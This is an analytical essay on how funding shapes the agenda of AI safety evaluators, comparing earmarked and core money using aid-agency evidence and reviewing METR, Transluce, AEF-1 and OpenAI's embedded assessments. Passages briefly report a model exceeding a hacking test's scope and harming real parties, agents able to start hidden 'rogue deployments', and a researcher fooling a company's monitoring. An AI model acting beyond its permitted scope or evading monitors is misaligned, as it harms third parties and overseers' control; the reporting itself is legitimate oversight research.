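On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government also announced a new team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. The minister in charge of testing Anthropic's models was therefore also looking to the company for growth.

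The government also said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its focus had been on security from the start, and Kyle said that the work wouldn't change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches technology and society, said he was deeply concerned, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

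Kyle and Birtwistle may both have been partly right. If the institute had done little work on bias, the announcement could have left its projects mostly unchanged while ruling out work on bias that it might otherwise have taken up. Counting its publications on bias before and after February 2025 would show how much it gave up.

On 3 June 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

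| | UK, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Stated priorities | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, foreign influence through adversaries' AI |
| Stated break with the past | No focus on bias or freedom of speech | An end to "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security |
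| New relationships | Home Office, defence laboratory | Main point of contact for industry |

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes Lutnick as saying the new American centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks". That phrase fits hacking, which an evaluator can demonstrate on a test network, much better than loss of control, whose most serious form has never happened. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes a stronger emphasis on the potential of commercial AI, alongside continued testing for safety and vulnerabilities. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a Washington advocacy group welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

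The work seems to have changed less than the announcements. As of January 2026, both bodies were still testing new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Loss of control isn't among the examples in Kyle's letter, yet five months later the British institute launched the Alignment Project to fund research on that problem. It has also kept publishing results that embarrass companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) responds to the institute's August 2026 report on a hacking test of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its usual practice at the time.

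A change of remit can matter even if existing projects survive. It affects whom an institute hires, which proposals its staff bother to write and which new problems it investigates. These effects take years to show up in publications.

Neither government needed an earmark to do this. In the binding test's terms, no grant E forced spending above the preferred share a, because the ministers changed a itself. A government that wants to redirect core money at WHO has to persuade the other member states in the Assembly, while Kyle could do it with an announcement. Core funding protects a body from any one funder only if several funders share control of it, and a state institute has only one funder.

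Unlike many private donors, both governments at least set their priorities openly. Those priorities matter to anyone who uses the British institute's reports. If it publishes nothing on biased AI decisions in 2027, the most likely reason is that a minister ruled out the subject in 2025.

### What METR's criticism of Anthropic shows about capture

Gyges and others predict that an evaluator so close to a company will go easy on it. METR's reviews from the autumn of 2026 are fairly strong evidence against that. In an August report, Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment to be low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with that conclusion but rejected much of the reasoning. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough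 to do great harm, and they found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and after its comments Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording and clarified some points but did not change any of their conclusions. The unused veto may still have had an effect, since people write differently when they know the subject can block publication, but it is hard to see much caution in the review. The reviewers also acknowledged that it was relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

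In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but went further by finding it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its rights this time and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but outsiders can't fully check the basis for those conclusions.

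These reviews are evidence against findings bias, because METR reported conclusions that Anthropic can't have liked. They are much weaker evidence about agenda bias. Anthropic's report covered the dangers of misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and METR reviewed its treatment of the first two, so METR was judging Anthropic's answers to questions Anthropic had chosen. Four of METR's 11 substantive posts in 2026 are reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

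METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is better evidence that METR sets its own agenda. METR chose to ask whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It got access to the companies' best internal models and private information about how they used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking. As part of the project, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled its monitoring software with modest effort.

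However, all four companies had to agree to take part, and METR's donors were already interested in loss of control. A harder test would be a subject that the donors had shown no wish to fund and the companies had shown no wish to open their records for. A study of users who become emotionally dependent on chatbots might qualify, and it would need the companies' private usage data. None of the 38 publications is about anything like this.

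## Choosing between core and earmarked money: evidence from UNDP and the World Bank

A donor who wants an evaluator to study emotional dependence on chatbots could nearly guarantee the study by earmarking a grant for it. Core money would let staff choose the subject, and so far they have chosen others. For about three decades, donors and aid agencies have argued over whether to earmark money, and researchers have recently begun to compare what earmarked and core funding achieve.

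### The case for donor control

People who pay experts usually know less about the work than the experts do. The experts can use that advantage to put in less effort, waste money or pursue their own aims, which political scientists call agency slack. A governing board should prevent this, but Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) explain in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* that boards often can't, because their members disagree about what the staff should do and rely on memos from the people they supervise. A donor that earmarks money can name the purpose, demand reports and stop paying without the other members' agreement.

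Some agencies do drift from their agendas. According to Devpolicy's *How effective is UN development support* (2023), a review of evaluations of UN country programmes, agencies competing for money have been too willing to take on short projects, arguing that more resources mean more effects. Future UN, a project on UN reform, links donors' move towards earmarking to their wish for control and their disillusionment with the performance of international organisations.

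Donors also have to justify their spending to parliaments, auditors and voters. A minister who gives core money can only say that the country paid a certain share of an agency's budget, while one who earmarks can point to a vaccination campaign. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2023), in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*, argue against earmarks but warn that multilateral organisations could lose their political support in donor countries if the move away from earmarking is badly managed.

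Earmarks can also bring in money that would not otherwise come. Heinzel and colleagues found that between 1990 and 2020 earmarked funds mostly added to core funding rather than replacing it. In the early 1990s the United States withheld a large contribution to the World Bank to press for reforms, and other donors set up a trust fund to cover the gap. Core money has since become scarcer. MOPAN, the assessment network, reports that contributions to the core budgets of international organisations fell by 19.1% in 2024. An organisation short of core money is often choosing between an earmarked grant and no grant, so evidence that core money works better is little help to it.

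An earmark can also broaden the work of an evaluator whose staff all share the same worries, provided the donor has different ones.

### The case for autonomy

Staff can change a plan that isn't working only if they control it. In *Trust funds and the sub-national effectiveness of development aid*, Heinzel and Reinsberg (2024) describe how donors to World Bank trust funds join supervision visits, place their own officials among the Bank's staff and send separate missions to check the accounts. Staff who used to answer to one board then answer to several donors, each with its own demands. An evaluator would have similar trouble if a grant specified tests for one AI model and the developer replaced that model before the work was finished.

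Earlier research cited by Reinsberg and Siauwijaya supports the general point. Ranjit Lall found that international organisations with more independence in practice performed better, and Dan Honig found that giving field staff freedom helped most in fragile states.

Core money also lets an organisation fund work that donors' earmarks leave underfunded. This is the argument most relevant to agenda bias, and it would hold even if earmarked projects were run as well as others.

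However, people who argue for autonomy often stand to gain it themselves. The agencies that Devpolicy criticises for chasing growth chose to do so themselves. Freedom from donors is safest when someone else, such as a board with several independent funders, can still hold staff to account.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

If donors' supervision prevents waste, earmarked projects should do at least as well as core-funded ones, and if it hinders the work, they should do worse. But comparing averages wouldn't show which is true, because donors and staff choose which projects get each kind of money.

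Donors may earmark funds for war-torn countries or untried methods, where any project would struggle, or insist on projects they want for political reasons. They may also prefer safe projects that bring good publicity, which would make earmarks look better than they are. A fair test would assign core and earmarked money at random. None of the four main statistical studies could do that, so each relied on a substitute.

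Bernhard Reinsberg is an author on all four papers, and Mirko Heinzel is an author on three. The papers use different data and methods, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four unconnected teams would be.

### Local growth around World Bank projects

Heinzel and Reinsberg divided the world into squares of 50 by 50 kilometres and examined 681 World Bank projects, approved between 1995 and 2014, that aimed directly at economic growth. Most of these were in fields such as transport, energy, farming and industry. The researchers then estimated how the economic output of a square changed when it had an active project the year before. In simplified form, their model is:

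ln(output) = α × trust-funded project + β × core-funded project + controls + square effect + year effect

The square effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes worldwide booms and slumps. Because output is in logarithms, a coefficient β corresponds to a proportional change in output of e^β − 1, so 0.0976 is a gain of 10.3%. The percentages below are calculated this way from the published coefficients.

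| Comparison | Gain from core-funded projects | Gain from trust-funded projects |
|---|---|---|
| Squares with and without projects | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| The same, after subtracting differences from before the money arrived | 8.5% | 5.9% |
| Squares re-weighted to match on output over the previous five years | 27% | 7.0% |
| Neighbouring squares only | 3.0% | 1.7% |

The second row most directly addresses the worry about harder projects. In places where the Bank had approved a core-funded project but not yet paid anything out, output was already 2.7% higher than the model would otherwise predict. In places where a trust-funded project was waiting for its money, output was 1.4% lower than predicted. This is consistent with donors earmarking money for more difficult places, and adjusting for it closes much of the gap.

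Re-weighting, by contrast, makes the gap much wider. Heinzel and Reinsberg put the gain from core-funded projects in that test at 275%, but their coefficient of 0.2394 gives 27%, so the larger figure is almost certainly a misprint. Even 27% is hard to believe as the effect of a project on local output. The comparison between neighbours is more conservative, since the grid lines have nothing to do with where officials wanted a project.

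Core-funded projects did better than trust-funded ones in every test, by a factor ranging from less than 1.5 to nearly 4, so the direction of the difference is fairly certain but its size isn't. The study counted a project as trust-funded if even one trust fund contributed, so it can't show whether a project with 90% earmarked money does worse than one with 10%. It measured growth only while projects were active, so it could have missed slower benefits from either kind of funding.

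### Ratings and supervision costs at five development banks

Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg compared evaluators' ratings of how well lenders designed and supervised 7,571 projects, more than four-fifths of them from the World Bank. After allowing for differences between countries, sectors and years, they found that earmarked projects scored about 0.06 points lower than others on a scale from 1 to 6.

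The difference was statistically significant only at the World Bank and the African Development Bank. At the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), earmarked projects did slightly better, though chance could explain that. Ratings of whether World Bank projects achieved their objectives also did not differ reliably. Donor control seems to have made the banks' work a little worse without visibly affecting the results, at least as the evaluators judged them.

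Earmarking had a larger effect on costs. Among 3,093 World Bank projects, yearly supervision cost about 1.5 times as much when the project had earmarked money. Ihl and colleagues describe the projects themselves as 1.5 times more expensive, which greatly overstates the finding. If supervision of a $2 million project normally costs $100,000 (5%, an assumed figure), earmarking adds $50,000.

To account for pet projects, Heinzel and colleagues used donors' preferences for certain types of loan. Trust funds contributed to around 80% of traditional investment loans but only about 35% of loans that support changes in government policy. They used the type of loan to predict how likely a project was to be earmarked, then tested whether projects with a higher predicted likelihood had worse ratings. This works only if the type of loan has no other effect on quality, so they also controlled for how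 well the Bank's other loans of that type did that year.

The estimated loss in quality rose to 0.47 points, seven times the simpler figure. But the same method implies that an earmark makes supervision about twenty times as expensive, which is not credible and is a reason to distrust the method's larger estimate for quality too. The smaller estimates, 0.06 points for quality and 1.5 times for cost, are safer to use.

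Pet projects make it harder for researchers to isolate the effect of paperwork, but for a board considering a grant they are also part of the harm, because a donor who controls the topic can insist on one.

### UNDP projects and whole organisations

*Core funding and the performance of international organizations* (Heinzel, Reinsberg and Zaccaria, 2024) studied up to 3,590 UNDP projects in 128 countries between 2004 and 2020. Projects that relied more on core money raised less money overall, but they met more of their objectives. The surrounding region also did better on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Judging projects by the size of their budgets would therefore have favoured the less effective ones.

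Selection bias is a particular worry here because UNDP has some choice over where its core money goes, and staff may put it into the projects they believe in most. UNDP's board also directs core money towards poorer countries, where the index has more room to rise. Heinzel and colleagues are suitably cautious, writing only that relying on core money "may result in" better outcomes.

MOPAN found a similar pattern across UNDP as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 the agency met more than 90% of its targets on average, but it was stronger on outputs, the things a project delivers, than on outcomes, the changes that follow. An AI evaluator might likewise complete every test in its contracts without making any AI system safer. MOPAN's assessment doesn't separate the effect of earmarks from that of other causes.

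Reinsberg and Siauwijaya compared whole organisations, using 64 MOPAN assessments of 32 organisations from 2009 to 2021. They separated the quality of an organisation's processes, such as planning and financial control, from the results it achieved. In the 46 cases with enough data, a rise of 30 percentage points in the earmarked share of funding was associated with a process score about 0.4 lower, or more than a third of a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from 0.13 to 0.66, so it could be small or substantial.

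The study found no link between earmarks and results. This may be because results depend on much that an organisation can't control, or because 46 observations are too few to detect a moderate effect. Processes and results were also largely unrelated in these data. The International Organization for Migration was among the worst on processes and among the best on results, while the Asian Development Bank was the reverse. UNDP also fits the theory poorly, since MOPAN counts UNDP's management systems among its main strengths even though about nine-tenths of UNDP's money is earmarked.

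Cause and effect might also run the other way, with donors earmarking money because they distrust a badly run organisation. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya think this less likely, since donors who lose faith often leave, as Australia left the UN's industrial development agency in 1988. They also used competition to approximate random assignment, reasoning that an organisation with many rivals in its field has to accept more earmarks. The estimated harm was about the same size but no longer statistically significant once they included all their controls. Competition may also damage an organisation directly, for instance by discouraging it from sharing information.

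### What the 2025 review adds

The review by Ihl and colleagues, from the German evaluation institute DEval and the Swedish Expert Group for Aid Studies (EBA), is the broadest survey of this research. They searched academic databases and aid bodies' publications for English-language work from 2005 to April 2024, and kept 36 publications that had real evidence and passed a quality check. Thirty dealt with processes, six with outcomes and three with costs, with some counted more than once.

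It is easy to read too much into the review's conclusion that core money achieves more. Only two of the publications it covers on outcomes include projects with core funding, and these are the UNDP and World Bank studies described above, so citing the review alongside them counts the same evidence twice.

The evidence on processes, much of it from staff interviews and MOPAN's assessments, is broader and mostly favours core money on flexibility and planning.

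Ihl and colleagues know of no study that compares core or earmarked funding with aid that donor countries deliver themselves. This gap matters for the donors' case because, if a government would otherwise run a project itself, an earmarked grant to the World Bank could be worse than core money but still better than the government's own project.

### Where earmarks have worked

Earmarks can start work that an organisation has neglected. Ihl and colleagues summarise case studies of three food and farming agencies in which earmarked money led organisations to take up subjects within their mandates, such as climate change, that they wouldn't have pursued on their own. The agencies did better when they used core funding to set standards and earmarks for projects in particular countries. An evaluator could similarly use core money to decide what a good test looks like and earmarked money to run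 it.

The evidence on emergencies is more mixed. World Bank trust funds have paid for work in conflict zones and other places where the Bank could not lend, and agencies such as the World Food Programme are used to raising money for one crisis at a time. But Heinzel and Reinsberg cite WHO's weak response to Ebola in 2014, when it could not move earmarked money to the outbreak. Earmarks seem to work once a crisis has been identified and donors are willing to fund it, while the first weeks depend on money that is already available and not earmarked. UNDP makes much the same argument in its 2025 appeal for core funding, which it says lets it be present before a disaster and stay after media attention fades. UNDP has an interest in making this argument, but it is consistent with what happened at WHO.

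Soft earmarks have a better reputation than tight ones. Based on interviews, Weinlich and colleagues linked soft earmarks to greater efficiency, better coordination and more local control, and Sweden's long-term support for the country programmes of three UN agencies helped the agencies plan. Ihl and colleagues draw the same conclusion from these sources, but no study in their review directly measured the effect of the degree of earmarking, which they list as a gap in the evidence.

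Evidence from the World Bank complicates the preference for soft earmarks. The Bank's rules forbid trust fund donors from tying their money to single activities within a fund, although staff often accommodate such wishes informally. The money for which the growth study found weaker results was therefore rather softly earmarked by UN standards, so soft earmarks may still do harm.

The other complication is a 2011 evaluation by the Bank's own evaluation group, which found that trust funds serving one country were the most effective, whether they had one donor or several, and that single-donor funds spread over several countries were the least effective. Restricting a fund to one country is geographically tight, but it made these funds fit national needs better. How narrow a restriction is may matter less than whether it lets the people doing the work choose their methods.

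Softly earmarked money is also harder to raise from some donors. UNDP's Funding Windows, which are thematic funds of this kind, still had only fifteen donors, mostly governments of rich countries. UNDP's *Evaluating the Funding Windows* attributes the lack of private and philanthropic donors partly to the funds being less specific than those donors usually want. This is discouraging for AI safety bodies, many of which depend on philanthropy. They may have to tell donors which risk a soft earmark addresses and what kind of result to expect, while keeping the choice of method for themselves.

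### A decision table for AI safety bodies

Nobody has tested these choices on an AI safety body, so the table below is inferred from evidence on aid agencies. Aid projects differ from AI tests, and the evidence concerns how well work was done more than whether it was the right work. The table also assumes that several funders share control of the core money, which they do not at a state institute.

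| Activity | Suitable money | Reason | Support from other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing topics and setting priorities | Core only | An earmark here would hand the agenda to the donor | Follows from the meaning of agenda bias |
| Standing staff, including security and legal staff | Core, or a soft earmark lasting several years | Uncertain income encourages temporary contracts | Moderate: staffing data from 15 UN agencies |
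| The first weeks of an incident investigation | A core reserve | Staff cannot wait for a donor or move restricted money | Limited: WHO and Ebola, agencies' own accounts |
| Later work on the same incident | Soft earmark | Donors will often pay once the problem is public | Limited: experience of humanitarian agencies |
| Inventing a test for a risk nobody can yet measure | Core, or a long soft earmark | Short grants favour quick results | Moderate: interviews and assessments |
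| Starting work on a neglected risk | Soft earmark | The donor corrects a gap and staff choose the method | Limited: climate work at food agencies |
| Running an established test on new models | Soft earmark, or a tight one at full cost | Both sides can specify the work in advance | Weak: mostly reasoning by analogy |
| Testing one named model by a fixed date | Tight earmark, if the body would choose the test anyway | The donor controls the model and the timing | Weak: mostly reasoning by analogy |

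A body should refuse a tight earmark if the donor has a stake in the result and also chooses the method, or if the work would not deserve a place on its agenda even with the money in hand. It should also refuse if core funds would have to cover a large part of the cost, including the extra supervision, or if the donor is converting its existing core grant into a restricted one. A small body has another reason to refuse, because the only two people who could do the work may also be the only two who could do something more important.

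Suppose a foundation offers an evaluator $500,000 to study emotional dependence on chatbots and lets it choose the method. If the evaluator had planned to spend nothing on the subject, the earmark affects how it spends every dollar of the grant. That would normally be a warning sign, but here it is the purpose of the grant. The evaluator should probably accept if it agrees that the subject is neglected and it has people who can study it.

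Now suppose a developer offers the same sum for a test of its own chatbot by March, using a questionnaire it has written. The developer would decide which product gets attention, what counts as dependence and, because the staff would be busy until March, which rival products go unexamined. This would be true even though the topic is the same and the results might be accurate. The evaluator should decline the offer unless the developer gives up control of the questionnaire and the evaluator would have chosen to test that chatbot anyway.

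## Writing rules that keep funders out of the work

An evaluator that is short of money can usually find a reason to accept a developer's questionnaire. Refusing is easier if the board wrote a rule before the offer came, because staff can point to the rule instead of arguing about a particular donor. A firewall is a set of rules that keep a funder out of decisions on topics, methods, staff or publication. The rules AI evaluators have adopted so far mostly guard against bias in findings, and few protect the choice of topics.

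### What each clause does

| Clause | What it prevents | Effect on findings bias | Effect on agenda bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may give | Money from developers, their staff or their investors | Strong, if it covers investors | Partial: the remaining donors have preferences too |
| Cap on any one source | Dependence on a funder the body cannot afford to lose | Partial | Partial |
| No funder say over publication | Vetoes, edits and delays | Strong | None |
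| No funder say over topics | Forbidden subjects and, in a strict version, tight earmarks | Little | Strong |
| No payment that depends on results | A bonus for a clean report | Strong | None |
| Recusal | Staff judging a company in which they have a stake | Strong | Little |
| Disclosure with each report | Hidden funders and conflicts | Partial: readers can discount the report | Little |
| Terms for free model use and access | Threats to withdraw either | Partial | Strong, if the evaluator chooses what to examine |

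These ratings are based on how each clause works, because nobody seems to have measured the clauses' effects at AI safety bodies. A developer that is barred from paying a bonus for good results can still order only the tests its model will pass, or hire a different evaluator next year. Disclosure doesn't cover studies that were never run, because evaluators attach it to reports.

A cap on each funder's share of a body's budget limits the damage when a funder leaves. If a funder supplies a share s of the yearly budget, and the body has reserves worth r years of spending, the reserves can replace that funder for r/s years. With half a year's spending saved, a body that loses a funder supplying 40% of its budget has 15 months to find another, while one that loses a funder supplying 20% has 30 months. A small body that can't meet a strict cap could get some of the same protection by saving more.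 The cap should count donors with a common interest as one funder.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Disclosure also has to come early enough for people to act on it. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It kept nearly all of them unpublished so that AI models could not learn the answers. OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch AI did not acknowledge this until it revised its paper on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems.

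In January 2025 a contractor complained online that mathematicians who wrote problems for the test had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI conceded that the group should have been more open. Epoch AI's contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train models on them. Epoch AI then published a fuller account, promised to be more transparent, and described a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

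Readers had good reason to doubt OpenAI's score because the company had paid for the test and held most of the answers, although nobody showed that it had trained on the problems. The mathematicians lost more than the readers did, because some might have declined to take part had they known who was paying, and the disclosure in December came too late to give them that choice. An evaluator could prevent a repeat by refusing any contract that hides a funder's name. The 50 problems protect the findings, but OpenAI's funding still influenced the decision to measure advanced mathematics.

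### How METR and Transluce changed or wrote their rules

METR has not taken payment from AI companies, but its rule on gifts from their employees has become stricter. It used to accept these gifts as long as the employees were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. Now, according to METR's *Why donate?*, it cannot accept gifts made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction.

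The old cap was loose enough to allow the 38% that Transluce received from developers' staff in 2025, provided none of the donors was a senior decision-maker. The new wording also covers gifts that an employee asks a charitable fund to make. It avoids a question about employers that match staff donations, as Google does, because an employee's gift could otherwise bring company money with it.

Under the old policy, several companies let METR use their models for free for research, even when it was not evaluating anything for them. Under the new one, METR still uses their free tokens. As METR has tightened its rules on money, in-kind support has become the main thing of value that developers give it.

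A body that refuses employees' gifts turns away a large group of donors, which may leave it with fewer people to work on neglected subjects and makes it depend more on the donors who remain. METR competes with AI companies for researchers, and in an earlier appeal for donations it described fundraising as a limit on its recruiting. METR also receives gifts through the donation website Every.org in unrestricted batches, so those donors cannot earmark them. This smaller arrangement probably does more for METR's freedom to choose topics than refusing employees' gifts does.

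Transluce accepts gifts from developers' employees and may accept paid work from developers. If it does paid work, it promises to disclose the payment and to require the developer to disclose it too, including when the developer shows the results to a regulator. With each set of findings on a particular system, Transluce also discloses money from the developer's immediate competitors and their staff. Anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, may not evaluate that developer's systems. Board members and contractors must also report conflicts of interest, and Transluce itself holds no shares in developers.

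Transluce's policy also has one of the few existing clauses about the research agenda. Under this clause, Transluce refuses funding that would "forbid areas of scientific inquiry or other work". This stops donors from ruling out a subject, but a grant to study deception would still be allowed and may occupy the staff for a year. If every donor funded only work on deception, Transluce could publish only on that subject without breaking the clause.

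### AEF-1 and the letter on embedded evaluators

Evaluators have also tried to agree on common rules. On 4 December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve organisations whose open letter Bak-Coleman criticised, published a standard called AEF-1. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so the evaluators wrote their own rules.

Under AEF-1, the developer of the system being tested must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. It must also use a checklist to disclose conflicts relevant to the evaluation, such as staff who also work for the developer. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to use the standard.

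These conditions all apply to evaluations that someone has already decided to run, so an evaluator could meet them all for ten years while testing only hacking.

The Forum's letter goes further. It followed promises by the heads of several AI companies, in September 2026, to admit embedded evaluators, who belong to outside organisations but work inside the company. Bak-Coleman compares them to the resident inspectors at nuclear power stations, though a government employs those inspectors. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out five conditions:

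- Evaluators keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company, and accept no reward that depends on their findings.
- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, covering a range of priority risks.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms. The company may redact only for a limited time and for listed reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
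- Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that will continue even if the findings are unflattering.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Only the second and fifth conditions have much effect on the agenda. Several organisations are less likely than one to overlook the same risk, and an evaluator with broad access can pursue a question the company did not expect. But the signatories don't say who decides which risks have priority, and others were already offering answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the British-American research group GovAI, recommends that assessments cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside companies, the security controls on those agents, and whether models are aligned. Four days after the letter, *OpenAI sets out what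 safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published its own four areas and seven principles, including time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

A week earlier, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* had warned that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people. GovAI's three areas are reasonable places to start, but they all concern how companies control their own models, and none would lead an evaluator to study how a chatbot affects lonely users.

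### The embedded assessments at OpenAI

The letter's conditions had their first large test on 16 November 2026, when OpenAI named four organisations as embedded assessors. The table combines the terms the parties have published. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of them.

| Assessor | Subject | What OpenAI pays for | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Tools and computing power; any fee not stated | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo proves it independently |
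| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Not stated | Mainly informs OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | Not stated; METR's policy rules out company money | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Computing power, devices and desks, but no fee | OpenAI approves the staff and any further access |

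OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and disputes, so the company has accepted that such arrangements need rules. But it has not provided the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

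OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI let in credible outsiders without being forced to, but is clear that it fell short of Altman's pledge.

The choice of subjects matters more for agenda bias than the fees do. All four assessments deal with alignment, or with safeguards during training and internal use, which OpenAI describes as the focus of this first phase. Transluce will review tests that OpenAI designed. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, calls this confirmation, where an assessor checks whether the developer's assessment supports its conclusions. Confirmation can expose a bad test, but it is less likely to reveal a missing one. Yet OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem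 with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for inviting outsiders.

Apollo's pilot has already run into this problem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would spend four months examining training, testing and internal use. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". If Meinke is right, OpenAI cut questions from the study without changing its findings, and no rule about money or editing would have prevented that. The pilot is a few weeks old, so OpenAI may still widen it.

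Goodfire is the hardest of the four to call independent. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which counts somewhat in its favour, but a company that has discussed a sale to OpenAI should not be anyone's main source of assurance about OpenAI.

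The best clauses in these agreements let the assessors disclose the limits of their work. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee said. Readers will therefore see some of the questions that went unanswered, which they could not learn from an ordinary funding disclosure.

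The public will still learn nothing directly about the models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. Transluce will have access to at least one of them but is not allowed to publish results on it. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also complain to the committee about access or redactions. The committee could act on a serious finding, but outsiders would have to trust it to do so.

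### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

People involved with the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first essay by sending him the AEF-1 standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that the standard runs to about 19 pages (the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' equivalent is about one page), ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields, and is still full of loopholes.

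The checklist question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors, so someone who left the developer last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention his earlier job.

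An evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment, which was literally correct. Bak-Coleman is right to criticise the question, but his source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, so METR disclosed a conflict that the checklist would have let it omit. Recusal would have been safer, because a reader who knows about the talks still can't tell which judgements they affected, and Anthropic's redactions had already made the assessment difficult to check.

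**Control by a competitor.** AEF-1 bars the company under test from financially controlling the evaluator, but the clause does not mention that company's rivals. OpenAI could control an evaluator that tests Anthropic without breaking this rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares that OpenAI held. This objection is therefore also correct. Goodfire may be an example, because Anthropic invested in it in April 2025 and it now assesses OpenAI, but Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over it. A rival's money could distort the agenda even if every test were fair, because OpenAI would benefit from an evaluator that examined only Anthropic.

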